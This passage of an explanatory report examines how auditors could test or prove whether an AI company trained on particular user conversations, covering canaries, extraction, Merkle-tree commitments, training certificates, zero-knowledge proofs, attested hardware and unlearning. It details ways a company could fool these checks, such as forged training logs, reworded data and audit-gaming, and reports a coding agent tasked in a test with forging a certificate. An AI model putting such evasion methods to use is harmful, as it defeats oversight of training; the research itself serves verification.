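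The canaries must also be as detectable as the user's text, which is a harder requirement to meet. If the auditor repeats each canary eight times and the user's text appears only once, the detection rate measured on the canaries will be far too high for the user's text. The canaries also need to resemble real conversations and enter the same stage of training at about the same time. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) makes some of its canaries from real private texts that it first removed from a test set, choosing texts whose openings differ clearly from all the others.

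The company must not be able to treat the canaries differently either. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, points out that someone who can recognise canaries could filter them out before training. The training pipeline might also discard some of them. The auditor would then wrongly count them as included, and would need records from the training run to notice the mistake.

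An auditor could use the same method to check a company's opt-out. The auditor would open many ordinary accounts, opt a random half of them out of training, and put canaries in all the conversations. If the canaries from the other accounts later ranked unusually high in the model but those from the opted-out accounts did not, that would be good evidence that the opt-out worked for accounts of that kind. The test would not show what happened to a particular mathematician's account.

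Nothing public suggests that Buckmaster, Alpöge or Thom planted canary strings in the disputed conversations, and adding one now would reveal nothing about earlier training.

### Extracting memorised text

A tester can also try extraction, which means giving the model a short prompt, such as the opening of a document, and checking whether it continues with the rest. If the model reproduces several sentences of unusual text that were not in the prompt, chance is not a believable explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore count extraction, along with canaries and watermarks, among the sound ways to prove that a model was trained on a text.

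*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) used this method to recover long books almost word for word from a commercial model, and describes its results as a loose lower bound on what the models it tested had memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varied widely between books and between models. It also notes that a model may have memorised a passage from a quotation elsewhere, without having trained on the book. The method may work less well on a private draft, which may appear in the data only once, than on famous books, which exist in many copies.

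Failure to extract a text is very weak evidence that it was excluded from training. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data, and could not recover any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The result also depends on whether the tester counts near-exact copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage with a measured probability of zero for an exact copy, but 86% for a copy with at most five small edits.

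Even a successful extraction does not always show that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and looked for 50-token passages that a model could finish when given the first 25 tokens. They then removed every exact copy of those passages from the data and retrained the models from scratch. The retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the removed passages.

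The main reason was that near copies remained, with a changed word or different punctuation. Liu and colleagues then removed every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, and the share fell to about 1%. The remaining cases were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

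They also produced the effect deliberately. They took a recent text that the models could not have trained on and created up to 2,000 damaged copies, for instance by replacing half the tokens with random ones. After brief training on these copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word. An ordinary search of the training data for matching phrases would have found nothing, so a company could truthfully report "no match" for a text that its model can recite.

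For a mathematical draft, as in a search of the training data, the most convincing passages are those peculiar to the author.

### Why these tests miss a borrowed idea

All these tests look for traces of particular words or signals, but the mathematicians are worried about an idea, which can survive complete rewording. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased training text may keep its sensitive content but no longer match the original string. Even a change of format weakened the trace when Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the LaTeX source of papers, the code in which mathematicians write them, and tested it on text from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect was only about a third as large. A worked exercise based on Buckmaster's draft would share far less wording with the draft than a PDF shares with its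 LaTeX source.

A model that is good at mathematics can give a high probability to an idea it never trained on, because a proof that has reached a certain point may have only a few sensible next steps, and the model can find them itself. As models get better at mathematics, a high probability for a correct lemma becomes weaker evidence that the lemma was in the training data. Arbitrary choices and errors remain useful evidence because mathematical skill does not help to predict them, but a model could learn an idea from the text and reproduce it without them.

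Directly measuring how much a draft changes a model's chance of solving a problem would not depend on wording, but it would require models trained with and without the draft and, if the effect were small, a great many attempts. If the draft raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, a tester would need more than 2,000 attempts with each model to detect the difference reliably, and a single attempt at Navier–Stokes used about 10,000 agents.

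## Records kept during training that can prove exclusion

A test on a finished model has to infer from the model's behaviour what went into it. A company that keeps suitable records while it trains can offer something better, an exclusion proof: evidence a third party can check that a given training run did not use a given text. The proof has three parts:

1. The company commits to its training dataset and shows that the text is not in it.
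2. It shows that the training run used that dataset and nothing else.
3. It does both for every earlier model that went into the new one.

Ordinary software can handle the dataset. Accounting for the training run is much harder, especially when the text in question is a single conversation.

### Showing that a text is not in the dataset

A company can fix the contents of a dataset with a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, use one in a system for valuing training data. The company hashes every document *d*ᵢ, then hashes the results in pairs:

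leafᵢ = *H*(*d*ᵢ), node = *H*(left ‖ right),

where ‖ joins two hashes end to end. It repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The published root is the commitment, and changing one comma in one document would change it.

To prove that a document is in the tree, the company supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier hashes upwards and compares the result with the root. To be able to prove absence, the company also sorts the leaves by hash before building the tree. Suppose the leaves have the hashes 12, 37, 58 and 91, and the user's text has the hash 45. The company shows that 37 and 58 are in the second and third positions. No leaf can lie between them, so 45 is not in the tree.

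The proof is small even with real hashes, which are 32 bytes long. For 2³⁰ records, about a billion, each of the two paths to the root needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Both paths and the two neighbouring hashes total under 2 kB.

The proof works only if the company sorted the whole tree, since it could otherwise have put 45 after 91. An inspector can check the order once using the list of leaf hashes, about 34 GB for a billion records, without reading any documents. Plain hashes leak a little information, because anyone who sees one can test whether a guessed text produces it. Adding a secret random number to each record would prevent this, but then users could not work out where their own text belongs in the order. Using one secret key for the whole tree, held by the inspector, would avoid both problems.

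A company could publish a flawless tree and still train on other data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their records show integrity, not that the training was carried out correctly. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap by looking for omitted data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is very difficult to verify that a disclosed dataset is complete without knowing which missing data to test for.

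### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure by which a company convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

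In one method, the company gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the training code and settings, the random seeds, and the saved checkpoints. The verifier picks a few segments of the run, retrains each one from the preceding checkpoint on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to accept any result within a set tolerance.

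For the remaining segments, Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test. A model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. They measure this for a text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on *d*.

*M* jumps just after the model trains on *d*, then gradually falls. If the company invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the jump is missing or too small.

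The company must also fix the starting weights and the order of the data in a way the verifier can check. Otherwise it could invent a false training history that ends in the same model, for instance by choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to the final weights.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they detect large deceptions better than small ones. Choi and colleagues write that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points. The overfitting test can also show only that the company used the data it declared, while proving exclusion requires showing that it used no other data.

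### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, set out to detect undeclared data as well. Their system produces a certificate during training, with one record for each step. In step *i*, the training program takes the current weights θᵢ, the optimiser state *s*ᵢ (figures such as running averages that it carries from step to step) and a batch of text *d*ᵢ, and computes

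(θᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ),

where *f* is the update program that the company declared at the start. The system builds each record in this order:

1. Before the update, it records short codes for the weights, the optimiser state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records codes for the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It derives a random number from the records so far. In 1% of steps, the number triggers a check.
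4. In a check, it reruns *f* on the same inputs. It compares the code for the weights, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the original results.
5. If the company wants to release a checkpoint, it records a hash of the whole checkpoint and a random sample of the weights.

Each record contains a signature and a hash of the previous record, and the system replaces the signing key after every step. The company must commit to the result of a step before it learns whether the system will check that step, so it cannot choose to cheat only on unchecked steps.

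The code for the weights has to be quick to compute, because the system computes it at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix *Q* with relatively few columns to get what they call a sketch, then hash the sketch. If someone changes one row of weights by δ, the sketch stays the same only if δ*Q* = 0. When *Q* has a single column, changing one weight always alters the sketch, but changes to two weights can cancel out. When *Q* has *l* columns, a change to a row must involve at least *l* + 1 weights to leave the sketch the same, and the more weights it involves, the more likely it is to include the one that a check compares.

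The batch gets two codes. An ordinary secure hash fixes its exact contents, and a rolling hash covers every passage of *L* consecutive tokens:

(*t*₁*a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *t*₂*a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *t*_L) mod *p*.

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the numbers that stand for the tokens, *a* is a fixed base and *p* is a large prime. In Liu and Sharma's sample code, *L* is 32. A user can hash every 32-token passage of a conversation and check whether the certificate contains any of the hashes. The system's public website stores the certificate's hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses an item it contains, so a negative answer is as reliable as the certificate.

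Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split across two processors, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In a small trial, the training loss was identical with and without the system, so the recording did not alter the model.

The researchers also inserted, removed and swapped training sequences. When they changed enough sequences to corrupt a model's behaviour, judging by earlier research on poisoned data, checking 1% of training steps detected the changes almost every time. In another test, they tried to alter a finished model's answers on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same, but they could detect every altered model they reported from its sketch.

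### One conversation in one step

In the tests with altered data, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which gave the random checks many chances to find one. If a company hides data in *k* steps and the system replays a fraction *p* of all steps, the chance that it replays at least one of the false ones is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 1%, replay has a 95% chance of catching a company that falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that falsified a single step. The 1% figure applies to Buckmaster or Thom, because a training run that goes through its data once may use a particular conversation in just one step. Even if the run repeated the data eight times, the chance would be under 8%. Raising it to 95% for a single step would require replaying 95% of the run, which would nearly double the cost of training.

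The sketches do not improve these odds. Leaving aside the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, Liu and Sharma prove that a run with *k* false steps passes with a probability of at most ε̄ᵏ, where

ε̄ = max(1 − *pg*/*N*, 1 − *p*).

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *g* is the smallest number of changed weights that could escape the sketch. Since *g* cannot exceed *N*, the guaranteed chance of detecting a false step is never higher than the replay rate, *p*, and it can be far lower. If *p* is 1%, the model has 2 billion weights, and a change to as few as 1,000 of them could escape the sketch, the guaranteed chance is only 1 in 200 million. That worst case is not very realistic, because training on a conversation normally changes nearly all the weights, and replay would then detect the false step in close to 1% of cases.

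The sketches require the weights at the end of one record to match those at the start of the next, so a company cannot pause the recording, train on a user's draft and resume. They also link the released model to the certificate, which prevents the company from presenting the records of a different run.

A company might also restart training each time the system catches it cheating. Liu and Sharma allow one attempt per registered run and count an abandoned run as a failure. They add that, at a replay rate of 1%, a cheating company would need about 100 full training runs on average to pass. But a company that falsified only one step would pass in 99 attempts out of 100.

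A training step cannot contain a conversation that the user had not yet written, so the verifier could skip the steps run before the conversation's date and replay every later step. This would be feasible if the conversation was recent and little training followed it.

### What the certificate takes on trust

Liu and Sharma assume the company is dishonest and controls the training script, the data and the computer's memory. The certificate must therefore come from a component the company can run but not manipulate. Their proofs assume this component is cryptographically secure. Their practical version uses a deliberately scrambled program that hides its keys in its code, and they assume nobody can reverse-engineer or imitate it.

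The evidence for this assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave a copy of the software to a coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours, but they did not commission a full security audit. A company with a strong motive could put in far more effort, and it would run the program on its own machines.

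A company could also hide training data by storing it in the update program *f* instead of the recorded batches. The system limits the program's size to prevent this. The limit would keep out a large dataset, but one lemma takes up less than a kilobyte, so someone would still have to read the program.

The strength of the certificate also depends on how much the company discloses:

- If the company discloses the training data, the procedure and the weights, the system can defend against both undeclared data and false claims of exclusion.
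- If it releases only the weights and the evaluation data, a verifier can check that the evaluation texts stayed out of training, but Liu and Sharma do not promise a defence against false claims of exclusion.
- If it offers only access through an API, the certificate supports no check.

To use such a certificate for its unreleased models, OpenAI would have had to disclose the training data and procedure privately to an inspector.

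### Proving every step in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an exclusion proof, the statement would be that running the declared training program on the committed dataset produced the committed weights. The company could keep the data and the model secret, but it would have to disclose the training procedure because the verifier has to know which computation the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret.

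ZkAudit, one system of this kind, fits the mathematicians' question well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how the company commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask the company to evaluate any function of the committed data or model and prove the answer. The function could check whether a given passage occurs in the dataset.

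To build such a proof, the company rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. A neural network's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry in the product is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the company replies with a short formula. If the sum is false, at least one reply will almost certainly be inconsistent. Because the proof covers every step, it would detect one hidden conversation as reliably as it would detect a thousand.

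The verifier can check a proof quickly, but the company needs far longer to produce one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which Kaizen, a system that proves complete training steps, takes 882 seconds to prove one step of an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years, for a model thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

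Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the company uses LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA proves one LoRA training step in 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The proof takes roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It has to account for every intermediate value, which requires a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory allocations for a model with 7 billion weights. These fit on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time. At the slowest rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about a month. The proofs still would not cover the data used to train the base model, which LoRA leaves unchanged.

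*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) binds proofs of fine-tuning to the origin of the data and to a stated policy. If a company's policy barred all records from accounts that had opted out, one proof would cover all those users.

Liang and colleagues' own system, zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, is much faster because its proof covers only the finished model. The company commits to that model, the auditor picks a text, and the company proves the model's loss on it. For texts of 512 tokens, the parts of the computation that Liang and colleagues measured took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof also can't show which data the company used.

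It could still make the membership tests harder to rig. An auditor could choose a mathematician's draft and get an unreleased model's certified loss on it, knowing that the company had not substituted a different model. But the test's detection rate would be as low as before.

### Training inside attested hardware

Companies can avoid most of this cost by using a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read or alter. When it starts, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded so that an outsider can remotely confirm which program is running, a process called attestation. For an exclusion proof, the program would accept only records from the committed hash tree, train on them, and sign a hash of the finished weights.

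In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this protection slows training on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 processors. Training took 13% longer for a conventional model with 41 billion weights, and 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion weights, only some of which are active for each token. Switching the conventional model to a less precise number format raised its slowdown to 24%. Nearly all the delay came from encrypting the data that the processors exchange, while the calculations ran at full speed.

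Asad and Grunseid used one machine, whereas companies train leading models on thousands of processors in many machines. The protection currently blocks the fast direct route between a network card and a processor's memory, so data passing between machines takes a slower path. These tests don't show how much that would slow training. Asad and Grunseid also did not test whether the protection withstands an attack, or measure the overhead of attestation.

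This hardware's resistance to attack matters especially when a company uses it to prove exclusion. Cloud customers use the hardware to protect their data from the company that runs the machines, but here the company under suspicion owns the machines and can take as long as it likes to tamper with them. The verifier also has to trust the chip manufacturer and read the training program, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it does what the company claims.

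Many older machines have this protection only in the central processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the protected part keeps the model, hands work to ordinary graphics processors, and checks random samples of that work. This has the same weakness as random replay, because the sample can easily miss a false calculation that affects only one step.

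| Method | Largest model tried | Cost | Chance of catching one false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 1% at best, with 1% of steps replayed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | Nearly 100% |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step | Nearly 100%, for the add-on only |
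| Attested hardware | About 43 billion | 11 to 24% more time | Nearly 100% if the hardware and the program are sound |

Of these methods, only attested hardware covers every step at a price a company might accept for a large model. But its guarantee is the hardest to verify from outside, because it depends on physical security instead of mathematics.

### The models that came before

Even a flawless certificate for one training run does not cover the weights that the run started from. Liu and Sharma make no claim about those weights, but assume that the verifier has them and that inspection would reveal any large amount of undeclared information. Inspection would not reveal a single conversation, as the low detection rates of membership tests show.

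The company therefore needs a certificate for the parent model too. The verifier can confirm that the starting weights of the new run match a checkpoint in the parent's certificate, then do the same for the parent's parent, until the chain reaches a model trained from random weights. The company also needs certificates for any other model that wrote training examples and any reward model that scored answers, because derived inclusion could otherwise go unnoticed. If any of these models has no record, evidence about the others cannot show that its training excluded user conversations.

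A company can close some of these gaps with dates. If it published a hash of an ancestor's weights in March, a conversation from August cannot have affected that ancestor, and nobody needs to know how the company trained it. Publishing a 32-byte hash of every major checkpoint would take almost no effort. For the August breakthrough by Buckmaster and Alpöge, hashes from July could have cleared all of a model's older ancestors, leaving only the most recent training to examine. OpenAI did not mention a commitment of this kind in either of its statements.

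### When one word changes

A hash tree proves only that an exact text is absent, and a user's exact text is unlikely to be in the training data even if the company trained on the conversation. Changing one word gives a completely different hash, so masking "Mara Lindqvist" during de-identification would be enough to change it. The neighbouring entries in a sorted tree don't help find the masked version, because similar texts do not have similar hashes. A company could therefore truthfully prove that the original message was absent while the masked version was in the same tree.

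Hashing short passages solves part of this problem. A conversation of 1,000 tokens contains 969 passages of 32 tokens. Masking one token changes at most 32 of them, so at least 937 would still match. The method is less robust for short messages. In Lindqvist's message, only about 30 tokens follow her student's name, so every 32-token passage might include something the filter had masked.

Comparing shorter passages would find matches in more heavily edited text but would also produce more false matches. For example, two mathematicians who have never met will both write out the Navier–Stokes equations and the standard definition of blowup. Shen and colleagues observe that overlap is a matter of degree, so whether a text counts as being in a dataset depends on its length and how unusual it is. The certificate should therefore state how many matching passages count as inclusion. If the company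 chose this threshold after seeing the user's draft, it could pick whichever value gave the answer it wanted.

No threshold can catch text that has changed throughout. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on damaged copies of a text, with half the tokens replaced, and the models still learned to recite it. If each token has an even chance of being replaced, a given 32-token passage has about a one in four billion (2⁻³²) chance of staying intact, so the certificate would almost certainly show no match.

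### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Even a cryptographically sound proof can mislead if it certifies a property slightly different from the one people care about. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrates this for systems that let a company prove facts about a model, such as its accuracy, without revealing the model. A company that knew the auditor's test data could craft its training data so that the model passed the test and failed elsewhere. In one attack, a model was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind.

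The deception was in the data. The company trained the model honestly on the committed data and computed the answers correctly, so it did not have to fake anything the proof covered. Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable, without breaking the underlying cryptography in any of them.

They did not study proofs of exclusion, but such proofs have a similar gap when training data is derived from user conversations. If a company had a model rewrite a user's draft and committed only to the new version, the proof would correctly show that the original was absent. To rule this out, the records would have to start before the company processes the data, with a commitment to the raw conversations and a proof of every change made to them.

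A company can try to prove that it trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. If the proof were valid, no one would need to search for a particular conversation, because the limit applies to all of them. Luck and colleagues also defeated this kind of proof by putting several copies of the target record in the data, since the limit holds only for each copy separately.

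As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose auditing with test data independent of both the model and its training data. For exclusion, the company could take a similar precaution by committing to its dataset and model before it learns which texts users will ask about. If it knew in advance that a certain mathematician would ask, it could reword that person's drafts and leave everyone else's unchanged.

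### A run that ended without a record

These methods have to be in place before training starts. A company can hash its dataset afterwards, but the hash shows only what the files contain now. The company also cannot recreate the random checks, which work because it commits to each step before knowing whether that step will be checked. If OpenAI did not keep such records for the runs behind the two mathematical results, it cannot produce them now.

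An inspector might be able to reconstruct part of the evidence from checkpoints, which companies routinely save during large training runs. Besides these, Choi and colleagues' method requires little more than the training data, its order and the random seeds. The inspector could rerun the segments of training in which a conversation would most likely have appeared and check whether training on the declared data leads from one checkpoint to the next.

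The comparison would have to be extremely precise. In a batch of four million tokens, a 4,000-token conversation makes up a thousandth of the text in one step, and a segment between checkpoints can contain many steps. A tolerance wide enough to allow for random differences between processors could easily hide the conversation's effect. The company could also retrain the whole model with a recording system switched on, but that certificate would apply to the old model only if the two sets of weights came out identical.

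## Removing data after training

A company that trained on a conversation, or cannot show that it didn't, may offer to remove it. This could mean any of four actions, which achieve different kinds of exclusion.

| What the company does | What it can then claim |
|---|---|
| Deletes the stored chat | No run-time access to that copy, once it has left the backups |
| Drops the text from future datasets | No direct inclusion in later models, and no derived inclusion if it also drops everything made from the text |
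| Retrains without the text | No direct inclusion in the new model, and no derived inclusion or influence if nothing in the new model's lineage depended on the text |
| Unlearns the text by altering the existing model | At best, little or no remaining influence |

Dropping a text from future datasets does not end its influence if the next model starts from the old model's weights or trains on its output. Unlearning can never show that the text was not directly included in the training data, because the company has already trained on it.

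For the same reason, removing data cannot settle either mathematical dispute. Buckmaster and Thom asked about the training of the earlier model versions that found the proofs, and OpenAI cannot change what those versions were trained on by retraining or altering its models now.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let *R* be the removal procedure, which takes the trained model *A*(*D*), the data *D* and the text *x*, and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

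Pr[*R*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ {*x*}) ∈ *S*].

Retraining from scratch without *x* satisfies this condition by construction, but costs about as much as the original training.

Approximate unlearning tolerates some difference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning* describes the certified kind, which limits how well anyone could distinguish the altered model from a retrained one. The usual form of the limit is

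Pr[*R*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ {*x*}) ∈ *S*] + δ,

together with the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. Take any outcome, such as the model completing a particular lemma. After removal, it can be at most *e*^ε times as likely as after real retraining, plus a small extra probability δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, it can be at most about 11% more likely. With both at zero, unlearning is exact.

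Many practical methods do not guarantee a limit on the text's remaining influence. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes one called amnesiac unlearning, in which the company records how much each text changed the weights and later subtracts those changes. This leaves indirect effects, because every later training step started from weights that the text had already altered. Other methods run training in reverse to raise the model's loss on the text. Even a certified method limits influence only if the company carries it out correctly, and the mathematical guarantee does not prove that it did.

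### Training in separate shards

A company can reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by planning ahead. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) summarises a method called SISA, in which the company divides its data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove a text, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, one removal takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

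Sharding saves less retraining as removal requests accumulate. If 100 users request removals and their texts are scattered at random, the requests will usually affect all 20 shards. Removing a single draft could also affect several shards if two co-authors pasted it into several conversations.

Sharding also works poorly for leading language models because much of their ability comes from training one large model on all the data. With 20 shards, each model would be trained on only a twentieth of the data, and the company would have to run all 20 models to produce an answer. A more realistic plan is to train on users' conversations only in a late stage and keep the checkpoint from just before it. To remove a conversation, the company would then repeat that stage and any that followed without it.

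### Why the final weights cannot settle the matter

If a company says it has retrained without a text, an inspector might hope to confirm this from the new weights. Thudi and colleagues argue that this is impossible in principle:

1. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights according to the average of the changes that the texts in the batch call for.
2. Different batches can have the same average. In a model with a single weight, texts that call for changes of 2, 4 and 6 have the same effect as texts that call for 2, 5 and 5.
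3. If the disputed text called for the change of 6, the second batch therefore produces the same step without it.
4. By replacing every batch that contained the text in this way, one gets a training history that never uses the text but ends in the same weights.
5. The weights are therefore consistent with both histories, and inspecting them cannot show which one took place.

In a real network the replacement only has to match within the tolerance that a verifier allows for hardware differences. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company could claim to have unlearned a text "without modifying the model at all". They therefore consider closeness to a retrained model the wrong test, and argue that an auditor can check only whether the company followed a particular procedure. This objection does not apply to the ε–δ inequality if the inequality is read as a statement about the probabilities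 of a procedure's results, not about one set of weights.

### A proof of repudiation

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, turned the argument into a defence against membership tests. If a test correctly identifies *x* as training data, the company can answer with a "proof of repudiation", a training log in which *x* never appears but which leads to almost the same model. Anyone can check the log by recomputing its steps.

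To make the log, the company replaces each batch in the true log that contained *x*. For each replacement, it draws other batches from the remaining data (200 in the main experiments) and picks the one whose effect on the weights is most similar to the original batch's. Kong and colleagues did this for small image classifiers with up to 5.75 million weights. They produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and at least 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

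Such a proof shows that the model could have arisen without *x*, but not that it did. In these experiments, *x* was always in the training data. Kong and colleagues claim only that the log raises a reasonable doubt about the membership test.

The log is nearly worthless as evidence of exclusion. If an honest company can always produce one, and a company that trained on the text can produce one 87.8% of the time, seeing the log lowers the probability of inclusion only from 10% to 8.9%. If the company that trained on the text can produce one 98.8% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.9%.

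The method fails for outliers, because no other data has a similar effect on the weights. Kong and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, no substitute has the same effect as *x* if *x* points in a direction that no combination of the other examples can reach. An original mathematical draft may be such an outlier, although published papers that use the same method and notation could supply close substitutes.

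### How exact a forgery has to be

The main reply is that an approximate match is not good enough. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a particular training step. An inspector can check these conditions on saved checkpoints, and every checkpoint sampled in the experiments satisfied them, including some that the earlier method would have judged forgeable. Small mismatches also grew during training into clearly different final models. In a talk on the paper, Baluta proposed that courts use the check to resolve disputes over copyrighted training data.

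That reply assumes that the verifier accepts no error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, so they compared the error that forging introduces with the error that arises from honest recomputation. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in a third, bfloat16.

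Forgery is easiest when the dispute is over one conversation, because the forger can keep the other examples in the batch. With one example in 100 replaced and training in bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error and sometimes about ten times larger. Companies often train large language models in bfloat16, and their batches can contain thousands of examples, which further reduces the effect of a single text. Suliman and colleagues still judge existing forgeries detectable overall, because the forger has to replace the text wherever it occurs and the error varied widely during training. But if a conversation appeared only once, an inspector would have only one step at which to detect the forgery.

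The inspector can improve the chance of detecting cheating by using the original type of processor and software settings that fix the order of calculations. Under these conditions, honest recomputation gave zero error in Suliman and colleagues' tests, so any mismatch would be suspicious. On a different type of processor, the same settings gave an error of about one part in a million.

Finding an exact forgery also appears to be hard. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may give the same step if their contents can be arbitrary numbers, but they conjecture that finding such a batch made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), the chance of finding a forging example at random is vanishingly small unless someone engineers the data.

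These replies support auditing the training process, but not inspecting the final weights. The audit is stronger if the company published a cryptographic commitment to its batches during training, because the company cannot substitute a forged history later.

### A cryptographic proof of removal

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a protocol that proves the procedure instead of examining its result. After every change to the model, the server publishes a commitment made of four hashes, which fix:

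- the model
- the training data
- the list of records it has removed so far
- the internal state that its training or unlearning method needs

When the server adds data, it proves that it ran the agreed training program on that data and that none of the new records is on the removal list. When users ask for removals, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning program and moved their records from the training data to the list. Each of these users also receives a short proof that their record is on the list. Since the server has proved that the list and the training data share no records, the user's record cannot be in the training data. Records can be added to the list but never taken off it, so the server cannot later return a record to the training data without being detected.

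Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, with 100 examples of ten numbers each. Proving the training took 4 minutes 32 seconds. Proving the removal of ten examples took 4 minutes 58 seconds with full retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning, and 53 seconds with reversed training. A user could check the individual proof in under a second, but checking the training proof took another minute and a half. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, proving the training took more than 24 minutes.

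*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a related system in which the company retrains the model without the record and proves in zero knowledge that it did so, with protection against forged data. Like other proofs of training, these proofs require far too much computation for a leading language model.

The guarantee also has gaps. If the agreed program is an approximate method, the proof shows that the program ran but does not show that the text's influence is gone. Eisenhofer and colleagues give each record a unique identifier tied to its user, and they do not cover the case in which the server adds the same text again under another identifier. Unlinking a record from its user would remove that identifier, and a masked or paraphrased copy would count as a different record. The protocol also relies on other methods to prove that the company answers users with the updated model.

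### Recovering what a model was supposed to forget

Recent experiments show why proof that an unlearning program ran is not enough. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model with 7 billion weights to recite these details. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of this data.

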